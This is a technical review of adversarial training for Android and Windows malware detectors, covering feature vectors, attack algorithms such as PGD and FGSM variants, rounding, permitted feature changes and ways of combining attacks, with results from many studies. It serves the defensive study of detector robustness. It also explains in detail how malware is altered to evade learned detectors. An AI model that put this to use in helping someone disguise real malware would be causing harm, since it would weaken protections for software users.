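# Training Android and Windows malware detectors against several attacks at once

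## How malware detectors are attacked and hardened

A malware detector decides whether a program is malicious, preferably before anyone runs it. Signature-based detectors compare a file with patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware, so they catch only malware that someone has already collected. New malware appears faster than analysts can examine it. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) cites Kaspersky's yearly count of detected malware samples, which rose from 33 million in 2020 to 109 million in 2022. Detectors that learn from labelled examples can flag programs no analyst has examined, but an attacker can often evade them by altering a malicious program without changing what it does. The altered program is called an adversarial example. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the defender alters malware in the same way, labels it as malware and trains the detector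 on it.

A detector hardened against one kind of alteration often fails against others. Researchers have therefore trained detectors against several attacks at once, used several networks together, and added separate models that flag manipulated inputs. A framework called principled adversarial malware detection (PAD) tries to give such training a mathematical basis. Most of this work concerns Android apps, and the rest concerns Windows programs. Whether training against several attacks protects a detector where single-attack training fails depends on what the attacker can change and how well the defender can search those changes during training.

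### From a program to a vector

An Android app comes as an APK, a zip archive. Its manifest file declares what the app needs and what it consists of, and its classes.dex file holds the compiled code. Drebin, an Android detector whose feature set many later studies adopted, extracts eight groups of yes-or-no features from these files. Four come from the manifest: hardware such as the camera or GPS, requested permissions, components such as activities and services, and intents, the messages through which an app communicates with others. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted system functions, permissions the code actually uses, calls that can reach sensitive data, and network addresses.

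Each fact becomes one position in a list, called the app's feature vector, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app with a 0 for the permission SEND_SMS, a 1 for READ_CONTACTS, a 1 for the system call getDeviceID and a 0 for setWifiEnabled. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) kept the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features, of which 8,619 are names of app components and only 247 are requested permissions.

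Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, which includes an import table listing the system functions (API calls) that a program takes from Windows. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) used only API calls as features for the detector in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. They found 22,761 distinct calls in their collection, so they represented each program as a vector of that many zeros and ones. These features are static, meaning that software reads them from the file without running it.

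A neural network then maps the vector to a probability that the program is malicious. If the probability reaches a threshold, the detector outputs 1 (malicious); otherwise, it outputs 0 (benign). Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The networks are small by current standards. Li and Li used two hidden layers of 160 units each, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues used three of 300.

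Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a malicious program contributes about 0.1 if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being malicious, and about 2.3 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight or input feature increases. Defenders use the gradient for the weights to improve the network, while attackers can use the gradient for the input features to find which changes to a program would most mislead the network.

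### What the attacker knows and can change

Evasion means altering a malicious program so that a trained detector labels it benign, whereas poisoning means corrupting the detector's training data. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested evasion on a Windows malware detector, a network with no protection against it. The network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, but 99.7% under four of the five attacks they tried.

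Those attacks were white-box: the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's output. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and studies define them differently. Li and Li's grey-box attacker, for example, knows the dataset, the features and the learning algorithm, but not the learned weights or the defence. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that researchers also disagree about whether an attacker who sees the probability as well as the label still counts as black-box. Defenders usually take the white-box case as their standard, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

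An attacker can modify either working files, in program space (often called problem space), or the vectors extracted from them, in feature space. Converting a file to a vector is easy, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* why the reverse is hard. Feature extraction generally has no inverse, because different files can share a vector and some vectors correspond to no file. It also has no gradient, so an attacker cannot carry the network's gradient back into the program. An attacker who finds a vector that evades the detector must therefore still build a working file, and Ling and colleagues add that even a working file built to match such a vector may be detected. Adversarial training nonetheless relies on feature-space attacks because they are fast, since they don't require rebuilding files.

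A feature-space attack needs a manipulation set, which defines the changes an attacker can realistically make without breaking the malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues assumed that an attacker can add API imports but never remove them. With three features, malware at [1, 0, 0] can stay there or move to [1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1] or [1, 1, 1]. Every absent feature doubles the number of options, so a program that lacks 20,000 of the 22,761 calls has 2 to the power 20,000 possible versions, too many to list.

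Most Android studies describe the permitted changes with a box constraint, a lower and an upper bound on each feature:

$$\underline{u} \preceq x' \preceq \overline{u}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered vector, and the inequality holds for each feature. A permission that the attacker can add but not remove has bounds 0 and 1 if the app lacks it, and both bounds are 1 if the app already has it. A system call that the attacker can insert or hide has bounds 0 and 1 in every app. For a feature that the attacker cannot change, both bounds equal its current value.

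The box replaces the usual limit in image research, where an altered picture must stay close enough to the original that people don't notice the change. Malware only has to keep working, so the change can be very large. In Li and Li's experiments, one attack on an undefended network altered an average of about 2,773 of the 10,000 features.

A box lets each feature vary independently, so it misses some real constraints. In the Drebin set, the "used permissions" group follows from the requested permissions and the restricted calls, so changing either can also change it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. Li and Li judged the problem minor for their attacks because most of their features are independent. In *PAD*, Li and colleagues argue that a defender can ignore the dependencies during training, because a detector that resists the worst vector in the whole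 box also resists every realistic vector inside it. They accept that this will probably lower accuracy on ordinary programs. The argument holds only if the box contains the vectors that working malware can produce.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

To harden a detector, the defender first needs an algorithm that finds damaging changes. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the malware vector $x$, $\alpha$ for the step size and $F$ for the loss. One step is

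$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \nabla_{\delta} F(\theta, x + \delta^{(t)}, 1)\right)$$

At each step, the algorithm changes the features slightly in the direction that raises the loss for the true label, 1. Projection then returns any feature that has left its bounds to the nearest permitted value. For instance, if a step lowers an unremovable permission from 1 to 0.7, projection resets it to 1. Features can take fractional values during these steps, so the algorithm rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1.

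Adversarial training places this search inside the ordinary training problem. In the notation of *PAD*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[F(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{x' \in [\underline{u},\overline{u}]} F(\theta,x',1)\right]$$

where $y$ is the program's true label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data and $x'$ must be a vector that the feature space allows. In words: choose the weights that keep the average loss low on ordinary programs and also, with importance $\beta$, on the most damaging permitted version of each malicious program. The "max" is the attacker's problem and the "min" is the defender's. Training alternates between them. For each batch of programs, an attack algorithm, called the inner maximizer, alters the malware against the current network. The defender then updates the weights on the result.

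Only malware enters the inner search, because developers of benign software have no reason to disguise it. The formula above keeps each original malicious program alongside its altered version, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues replaced the original with the altered one. The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between robustness and everyday accuracy. *PAD* sets it to 0.01 for one of its detectors because larger values hurt accuracy on the test set.

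*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the min-max form, which comes from robust optimisation, the standard account of adversarial training. If the loss stays small even at the true maximum, no permitted change can fool the network on those examples. The true maximum is hard to find because a network's loss has many separate peaks over its inputs, and for binary vectors the exact search is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Training therefore uses the best change the inner maximizer finds, and a weak maximizer can produce a detector that has a low training loss but is still vulnerable.

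Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached had very similar losses. This was somewhat reassuring, but it concerned small changes to pixels, and malware detectors trained with one maximizer have often failed against another. The same paper describes training against multiple adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum, which is the basic argument for combining attacks.

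### Two meanings of "ensemble adversarial training"

The term "ensemble adversarial training" has two uses, which lead to different detectors. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used it for training one network on examples made against other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that training with a fast single-step attack can produce a network whose gradients mislead that attack, so the altered examples become easy to classify while stronger attacks still succeed. They therefore added examples computed on separate networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained could not weaken those examples. The result is still a single network. In tests on image classifiers, it was robust to black-box attacks, and one such model won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences.

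In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues instead trained the ensemble itself. They averaged the predictions of several networks, attacked the average, and updated all the networks on the resulting examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, two networks trained jointly were more robust than two hardened separately and then combined, and more robust than a single larger network with about the same total number of parameters. Li and Li's malware ensembles follow this approach, but use a weighted combination of the members' raw outputs instead of a plain average of their predictions.

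### Datasets and measures

Three collections of Android apps supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Malicious apps | Benign apps | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5,560 | 42,333 | before 2013 |
| Androzoo, as Li and Li sampled it | 15,467 | 91,295 | July–December 2017 |
| Malscan | 11,583 | 11,613 | 2011–2018 |

The original Drebin collection covered 123,453 benign apps, of which Li and Li could download 42,333. They count 5,615 malicious apps, while *PAD* counts 5,560. The Androzoo dataset is a small part of AndroZoo, a public repository that now lists more than 27 million apps. The labels for the Androzoo and Malscan sets come from VirusTotal, which runs a file through about 70 antivirus scanners. An app counts as malicious if at least five scanners flag it and as benign if none does. Apps with one to four detections are excluded, which probably makes the task easier than in practice.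 Al-Dujaili and colleagues collected 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows programs and used 19,000 of each.

The main measure of a detector under attack is its detection rate, the share of attacked malware that it still catches. The evasion rate is the share it misses, so the two sum to 100%. Android studies often report the detection rate as "accuracy", because every program in the attack test is malicious.

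Without an attack, the false-negative rate is the share of malware that the detector misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that it wrongly flags. Accuracy, the share of all programs classified correctly, can flatter a detector when malware is scarce. On Drebin, labelling every app benign would score 88%. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision (the share of flagged programs that really are malicious) and recall (the share of malware caught):

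$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a detector misses 2% of the malware in a Drebin test set of 1,112 malicious and 8,467 benign apps. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 3.5%, false alarms increase from 42 to 296. Accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 96.7%, but F1 falls from 97.1% to 87.3%. On a balanced set such as Malscan, the same rise would lower F1 by only about 1.5 points.

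## Choosing which attacks and feature changes to train against

Before training, a defender has to choose which attack algorithms will search for damaging changes and which changes those algorithms may make. A poor choice of either leaves regions of the feature space out of training, and an attacker can use them.

### What training against one attack leaves open

Later work cites a 2018 experiment by Al-Dujaili and colleagues as the reason for combining attacks. They trained their Windows network separately against each of four attacks, then tested each resulting detector against all four. They also tested the detectors against a fifth attack, an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues that raises the network's benign output instead of its loss.

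Two of the four are forms of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). At each step they move every feature by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and at the end they round the result to zeros and ones. One form, dFGSM, rounds at a fixed threshold, and the other, rFGSM, rounds at random thresholds. The other two attacks keep every feature at zero or one throughout. At each step, bit gradient ascent (BGA) switches on every absent feature whose gradient is at least the root mean square of all the features' gradients, while bit coordinate ascent (BCA) switches on only the feature with the steepest gradient.

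The table gives the percentage of attacked malware that each detector missed.

| Trained against | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Every detector resisted the attack it was trained on. The BCA-trained detector missed only 7.9% of malware under BCA, but 99.5% under either form of FGSM, which is hardly better than no defence. Training with dFGSM gave reasonable protection against the other three training attacks but almost none against Grosse's. Only the rFGSM-trained detector had no severe weakness, though it still missed 35% of malware under Grosse's attack.

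Al-Dujaili and colleagues also estimated how many distinct malware vectors each network was trained on. BCA produced about as many as ordinary training, and rFGSM about four times as many, which fits their results. But the count is only a rough guide, because where the new vectors lie also matters. BGA produced 3.5 times the ordinary number and dFGSM 2.6 times, yet the BGA-trained detector missed 39.6% of malware under dFGSM, while the dFGSM-trained one missed 7.3% under BGA.

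These results are old and come from one collection of Windows programs, and the broad protection that training against rFGSM seemed to give did not carry over to Android. In *PAD*, Li and colleagues trained a detector against a version of rFGSM that could remove features as well as add them. On Malscan, the detector caught 99.16% of malware under rFGSM but 6.00% under PGD-ℓ1, which changes one feature at a time. On Drebin, the figures were 97.46% and 44.46%. The Malscan detector also caught only 9% under 100 steps of BCA, an attack the Windows detector had withstood.

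A detector can also fit too closely to the strength of the attack it trains against. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors designed to keep up as malware changes over time. It used PGD attacks with two limits on the size of the change, one four times the other. The detector without adversarial training failed every time at both limits. The protection gained by training at the smaller limit fell sharply at the larger one, which the paper calls "robustness overfitting".

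Adversarial training was still a reasonable place to start. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences on two malware datasets, and all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

### Four ways to follow the gradient

The mixtures in later work consist mostly of variants of PGD. Plain PGD moves each feature in proportion to its gradient and often stalls. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. If the network gives a malicious program a 0.999 probability of being malicious, that error is 0.001. The steps are then so small that the search barely leaves its starting point, even if a larger change would fool the network.

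The remedy is to use the gradient only for direction and to fix the length of the step:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha_p\, e_p\right), \qquad e_p = \arg\max_{\|e\|_p = 1} \langle g, e \rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the current vector, and $\langle g, e \rangle$ estimates how much a small step in direction $e$ would raise the loss. The direction $e_p$ has the largest estimated rise among all steps of length 1, so it depends on how length is measured. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single feature. For a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), the three norms give the following directions.

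| Attack | Direction of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | ±1 for the feature with the largest gradient, 0 for the rest | (1, 0, 0) |
| PGD-ℓ2 | the gradient divided by its Euclidean length | (0.86, −0.43, 0.29) |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | the sign of each gradient | (1, −1, 1) |

Under the ℓ1 norm, all features share one limit on total change, so an attack does best by putting the whole change into the feature with the steepest gradient. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each feature has its own limit, so the attack moves them all the full distance. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack spreads the change across features and moves those with steeper gradients further.

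The attacks produce very different vectors over many steps. In Li and Li's training, PGD-ℓ1 took 50 steps of size 1, so it could change at most 50 features. PGD-ℓ∞ took 100 steps of 0.01, enough to move every changeable feature from 0 to 1. PGD-ℓ2 took 100 steps of length 1. Such a step, spread evenly over 10,000 features, moves each by only 0.01, but if one feature has nearly all of the gradient, the same step can flip it. In their tests on an undefended network, one attack that changes a single feature at a time altered an average of 4.48 features, while PGD-ℓ∞ altered thousands.

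This family also explains the failures in the cross-attack tests. BCA is PGD-ℓ1 restricted to additions, and repeated FGSM is PGD-ℓ∞. The BCA-trained Windows detector was trained on malware with a few well-chosen additions and failed when many features changed at once. Training with rFGSM exposed the Malscan detector to malware with many changes, and it failed when only a few features changed. The box constraint allows both kinds of malware because it doesn't limit the number of changes. An exact search of the box would cover both, but these attacks follow different paths and stop in different parts of it.

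A fourth variant, PGD-Adam, takes its steps from Adam, an optimiser that researchers normally use to train a network's weights. For each feature $j$, Adam keeps a running average $m_j$ of recent gradients and another, $v_j$, of their squares, and moves the feature by roughly

$$\alpha\, \frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

While the gradient stays steady, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the step resembles PGD-ℓ∞. When the gradient keeps changing sign, the average shrinks towards zero and the feature changes more slowly. In *A Framework*, Li and colleagues trained detectors with this attack, running it from several random starting points near each program and keeping the result with the highest loss. The detectors resisted many grey-box attacks but remained weak against white-box versions of Grosse's attack, BCA and PGD-ℓ1. All three change one feature at a time, and training with Adam and random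 restarts did not fix this weakness.

### Rounding back to zeros and ones

All four variants end with a rounding step. The simplest rule rounds to the nearest permitted value, which for a yes-or-no feature means a threshold of 0.5. Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1.

Rounding matters because the attack raises the loss at the fractional vector, while the detector trains on the rounded one. Suppose an attack moves 30 absent features to 0.4 each and the network then labels the program benign. Rounding at 0.5 sets all 30 back to 0 and returns the original malware, so the network learns nothing from the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) measured this loss of strength on Malscan, using an attack that tends to make small fractional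 changes. Against an undefended network, the attack succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of the two simple rounding rules and 100% of the time with the paper's own rounding method. An attack that loses half its successes to rounding is also a weak inner maximizer for training.

The 2018 experiment is a fairly clean test of how rounding affects training, because dFGSM and rFGSM differ only in how they round. Training with rFGSM, which uses random thresholds, instead of dFGSM cut the share of malware missed from 27.4% to 6.8% under BCA and from 99.2% to 35.0% under Grosse's attack. It also raised the false alarm rate. Of the 3,800 benign programs in the test set, the undefended network wrongly flagged 8.2% (about 312), the dFGSM-trained one 9.6% (about 365) and the rFGSM-trained one 11.8% (about 448).

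### Which features the attack may change

Li and Li defined their manipulation set by deciding, for each of the eight Drebin feature groups, whether an attacker could add a feature (change 0 to 1) or remove or hide one (change 1 to 0).

| Feature group | Features | Add | Remove or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 17 | Yes | No |
| Requested permissions | 247 | Yes | No |
| App components | 8,619 | Yes | Yes |
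| Intents | 866 | Yes | No |
| Restricted API calls | 118 | Yes | Yes |
| Used permissions | 20 | No | No |
| Suspicious API calls | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Network addresses | 94 | Yes | Yes |

An attacker can declare a permission the app doesn't need, but deleting one it needs may break the app. Component names count as removable because renaming a component removes its old name from the feature vector. Used permissions are side-effect features, which an attacker cannot set directly.

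By this count, 8,850 of the 10,000 features can be added or removed, 1,130 can only be added, and 20 are fixed. The groups are coarse. Li and Li note, for instance, that content providers, one type of component, are hard to insert and that only some API calls can be hidden. Their set of allowed changes is still much larger than that of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, whose attacker could only add features.

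Allowing removals also rules out a simpler defence, the monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature is added. Adding features can't help an attacker evade such a detector, but Li and colleagues point out in *PAD* that it fails against attackers who can also remove them, and that monotonic detectors tend to lose a good deal of accuracy anyway.

*PAD* instead leaves many of the easily changed features out of the vector. Li and colleagues dropped the names of packages and components because an attacker can insert or rename them. They kept hardware, permissions and some intents, which an attacker can add but not remove, and API calls, some of which an attacker can hide. Hiding a call can introduce other calls that the detector looks for, which may help the defender. Dropping features leaves the attacker fewer features to manipulate, but it also discards whatever those features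 revealed about ordinary malware.

Sometimes the defender cannot draw up such a list. In a 2019 malware classification challenge, the organisers supplied anonymised features, so the entrants did not know what each one represented. In *A Framework*, Li and colleagues therefore trained with small changes to any feature, whether or not a working program could produce them. The features recorded short sequences of Windows API calls, so inserting a single call would have altered several features.

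### How wide to make the set

Li and Li argue for making the set as large as possible, on the strength of a short theorem. Let $\check{M}$ and $\hat{M}$ be two sets of permitted changes to the same malware vector $x$. Then, for a fixed network,

$$\check{M} \subseteq \hat{M} \;\Longrightarrow\; \max_{\delta \in \check{M}} F(\theta, x+\delta, 1) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \hat{M}} F(\theta, x+\delta, 1)$$

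Every change in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set's maximum is at least as high. The argument in *PAD* for training on the whole box relies on the same fact.

The theorem requires an attack that finds the true maximum loss, and gradient attacks don't guarantee that. Suppose adding feature A would raise the loss from 0.1 to 2.0, adding B would raise it to 0.5, and adding both would raise it to 0.4. If only A is permitted, the attack reaches 2.0. If both are permitted and the gradient at the start is steeper for B, an attack that adds one feature at a time adds B first and stops at 0.5, because then adding A would lower the loss. The larger set of permitted changes therefore produces a weaker training example. Li and Li acknowledge this condition and report that their PGD attacks followed the theorem well in preliminary experiments.

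The argument for training against a wide set of changes is that the defender rarely knows which ones an attacker will use. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an attacker can modify almost any static feature by padding a program with useless content, so a short list of permitted changes will probably miss some. Li and Li therefore train on the union of all the sets an attacker might have. Their box is slightly larger than this union because it also contains combinations of changes from different sets.

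Training against a wide set of feature changes can raise the false-positive rate on benign programs, which the theorem does not cover. If the set is so wide that altered malware can have exactly the same vector as a benign app, the network must misclassify one of them. Li and Li's box comes close to this. Altered malware can match a benign app in 8,850 features and differ only in a few permissions, intents and hardware entries that it cannot remove, and perhaps in the used permissions. After training with rFGSM on this set, the false-positive rate on Drebin rose from 0.32% to 2.45%, or from about 27 false alarms to 207 among 8,467 benign test apps, while on Androzoo it rose only from 0.48% to 0.66%. Both comparisons are with an undefended network, so the increases reflect the training as a whole, not just the set's width.

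A rise of two percentage points in the false-positive rate can decide whether a detector is usable. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for robust Android detectors that excludes any entry with a false-positive rate above 1% before testing its robustness. It also limits the attacker to 100 feature changes, far fewer than a box over thousands of features allows. A detector trained on the full box produces more false alarms in exchange for protection that such a test doesn't measure.

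A wide set can also direct training towards vectors that no attacker could produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hardened a malware classifier with PGD and with another feature-space search, run both with and without rules to keep the features consistent, then attacked it with AIMED, which alters the programs themselves. None of the training helped noticeably, even with four times the budget. The feature-space attacks had changed either a handful of features or nearly all of them, while AIMED's examples lay in other directions and stayed closer to the original programs. Because the searches are approximate, widening the set helps only in the regions of feature space that one of the training attacks actually reaches.

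## Combining the attacks during training

Because each gradient attack searches its own part of the box, a defender can run several on the same malicious program and train on the altered versions they find. The five main ways to turn these examples into a training loss are to pool them, average their losses, keep only the worst one, repeat that choice over several rounds, or choose among the attacks at every step. These methods differ in which altered programs the network learns from and how much computing they need.

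### Pooling and averaging

In pooling, the defender runs every attack once, labels the results as malware and adds them to the training data. If $D$ is the original data and $A_i$ is the set of examples from attack $i$, the network minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} F(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{x'\in A_i} F(\theta,x',1)$$

Training on a fixed pool of adversarial examples takes little compute, but the examples stay the same while the network changes. An attacker can search for new examples using the retrained weights, which the defender never did during training.

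*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) introduces an attack called LAMLAD and defends three detectors against it by training on examples pooled from its variants. In LAMLAD, one language model proposes Drebin features to add to a malicious app, and another judges whether the result still looks malicious. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, and the four ways of assigning them to the two roles gave four variants of the attack. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 50 examples from each variant, 200 in total, to a training set of 32,000 apps.

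Before retraining, the variants succeeded between 86% and 98% of the time. Retraining cut the average success rate by 31% for a linear detector, 33% for a neural network, and between 40% and 48%, depending on the variant, for a detector built from decision trees. Even if these are percentage points, the more favourable reading, attacks on the linear detector and the neural network still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The four variants are also similar, since they all add a few features and remove none, and Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested the retrained detectors on no other attack. The experiment therefore suggests that a few pooled examples help against a familiar attack, but does not show whether they help against a different one.

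Averaging brings the attacks into the training loop. For every batch, all $n$ attacks run against the current weights. If $h_i(x)$ is the vector that attack $i$ returns, the inner maximum in the training objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta, h_i(x), 1)$$

Training on the average loss over $n$ attacks requires running $n$ attacks per batch. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a version that needs less computation because it runs only one randomly chosen attack per batch. Over many batches, this reduces the same average loss.

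### Keeping only the worst example

The max mixture (MaxMA) also runs every attack, but trains only on the result with the highest loss:

$$\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}} F(\theta, h_i(x), 1)$$

Training on the average prepares a detector for an attacker who picks an attack at random, while training on the max prepares it for one who picks whichever attack works best on each program. Suppose that 10 of 100 malicious programs evade a detector under attack A and 10 under attack B. The average evasion rate is 10% whether or not the two groups overlap. If they don't overlap, an attacker who can use both attacks gets 20 programs past the detector.

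Malware authors can usually try more than one method, which favours the max. Averaging has a practical advantage because it uses all the examples. The max keeps only the example with the highest loss, so the network may get very little training on an attack that seldom produces it.

Researchers compared the two strategies on images before anyone applied them to malware. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes both and proves that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. The proof uses a simple artificial task in which each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it.

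Suppose a classifier uses one strong feature and 10,000 weak features that average 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400, which reverses it, but hardly affects the strong feature. An attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong feature but moves the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the first attack, and one that relies on the sum resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this setting no classifier averages better than 50% accuracy over the two attacks.

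The theorem doesn't apply directly to Android detectors because it concerns two sets of permitted changes, each with its own size limit, whereas all the attacks in the Android mixtures share one set. But some of the tension may remain, because the features that still identify malware after thousands of scattered changes aren't necessarily the ones that survive a few well-chosen changes.

The trade-off was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. A network trained on ℓ∞ alone was 71.0% accurate under that attack, and one trained on ℓ1 alone was 66.2% accurate under ℓ1. When the attacker could choose between the two, the ℓ∞ network was only 16.4% accurate. Training on both attacks raised this to 61.1% with the max and 59.4% with the average. Across their experiments, networks defending against several attacks were usually 5 to 10 percentage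 points less accurate than networks that had to resist only one.

They also found that training against any mixture of gradient attacks could make a network look robust when it isn't. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained against three gradient attacks learned internal thresholds that left the loss flat around each image. The gradient attacks then had no slope to follow, so the networks appeared robust. Attacks that don't use gradients cut one such network's accuracy to 52%.

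### Repeating the choice, or making it at every step

An attacker can also combine attacks on a single input. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting one budget between two kinds of change. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network trained with the max fell from 83.8% when the attacker had to choose between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation to 62.6% when the attacker could blend them. Malware attackers have even more freedom, because the box sets no shared budget.

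Li and Li therefore proposed the iterative max mixture (iMaxMA), which runs the max mixture again from its own result:

1. Set $x_0$ to the original malware vector.
2. In round $k$, run every attack from $x_{k-1}$.
3. Let $x_k$ be the result with the highest loss.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the loss has almost stopped changing.

They used up to five rounds, and only for testing. Training the max mixture with five rounds would take up to five times as much computation.

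The stepwise mixture (SMA) makes the choice inside a single attack. At each step it tries the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ directions from the same point and keeps the best:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha_p e_p\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)},\; p\in\{1,2,\infty\}} F\left(\theta, \mathrm{round}(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}), 1\right)$$

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) introduced this idea in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, where they called it multi steepest descent and used it on images. Li and colleagues adapted it to malware in *PAD*, where the score also depends on a second model that flags manipulated inputs. They added the rounding because it improved robustness in early experiments. Rounding affects only the comparison, and the search continues from the unrounded vector.

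Stepwise selection takes fairly little computation because the three directions start from the same point and can share one gradient. Fifty steps require 50 gradient computations and 150 evaluations of the loss, whereas three separate 50-step attacks require 150 gradient computations.

A small example shows how the strategies can differ. A detector uses three yes-or-no features, and a malicious program starts with none of them. The detector misses the program if the loss exceeds 0.69, because the network's probability of malware is then below 0.5.

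| Features | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The defender has two attacks. The first is a greedy attack that flips whichever feature raises the loss most and stops when no flip would raise it further. It stops at 100, with a loss of 0.50, because adding either of the other features would lower the loss. The second attack flips all three features at once and reaches 111, with a loss of 0.60. Pooling and averaging train on 100 and 111, and the max mixture trains on 111 alone. The detector already catches both versions, and none of the three methods trains on 011, the only version that evades it.

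If the max mixture runs a second round from 111, flipping every feature leads back to 000, but the greedy attack removes the first feature and reaches 011, with a loss of 0.90. (Undoing an addition is always permitted, because the original program lacked the feature.) The stepwise mixture also reaches 011. Its first step compares 100 with 111 and takes 111, and its second compares 011 with 000 and takes 011. Combining the attacks thus finds 011 in two moves, although neither attack could find it in a single run from the start.

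The image experiments gave a similar result. The table shows the percentage of images that Maini and colleagues' networks classified correctly when the attacker could choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Average | Max | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34.9 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 |

Tramèr and Boneh had found the max slightly ahead of the average on CIFAR-10 with two attacks, but in these figures, with three attacks, the average was ahead by 5.7 points. Neither strategy is reliably better, even against the attacker that the max is supposed to represent.

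The max and the average were also hard to tune. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to strengthen the ℓ1 attack during training to get reasonable results from either. Across the many training settings they tried, the max exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of them, while stepwise training exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

For malware, researchers have only arguments, and no experiments, to guide the choice between the max and the average. Li and Li trained with the max, as did Li and colleagues when they later retested the method. Neither group trained a detector on the average for comparison.

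### One Android network trained against four attacks

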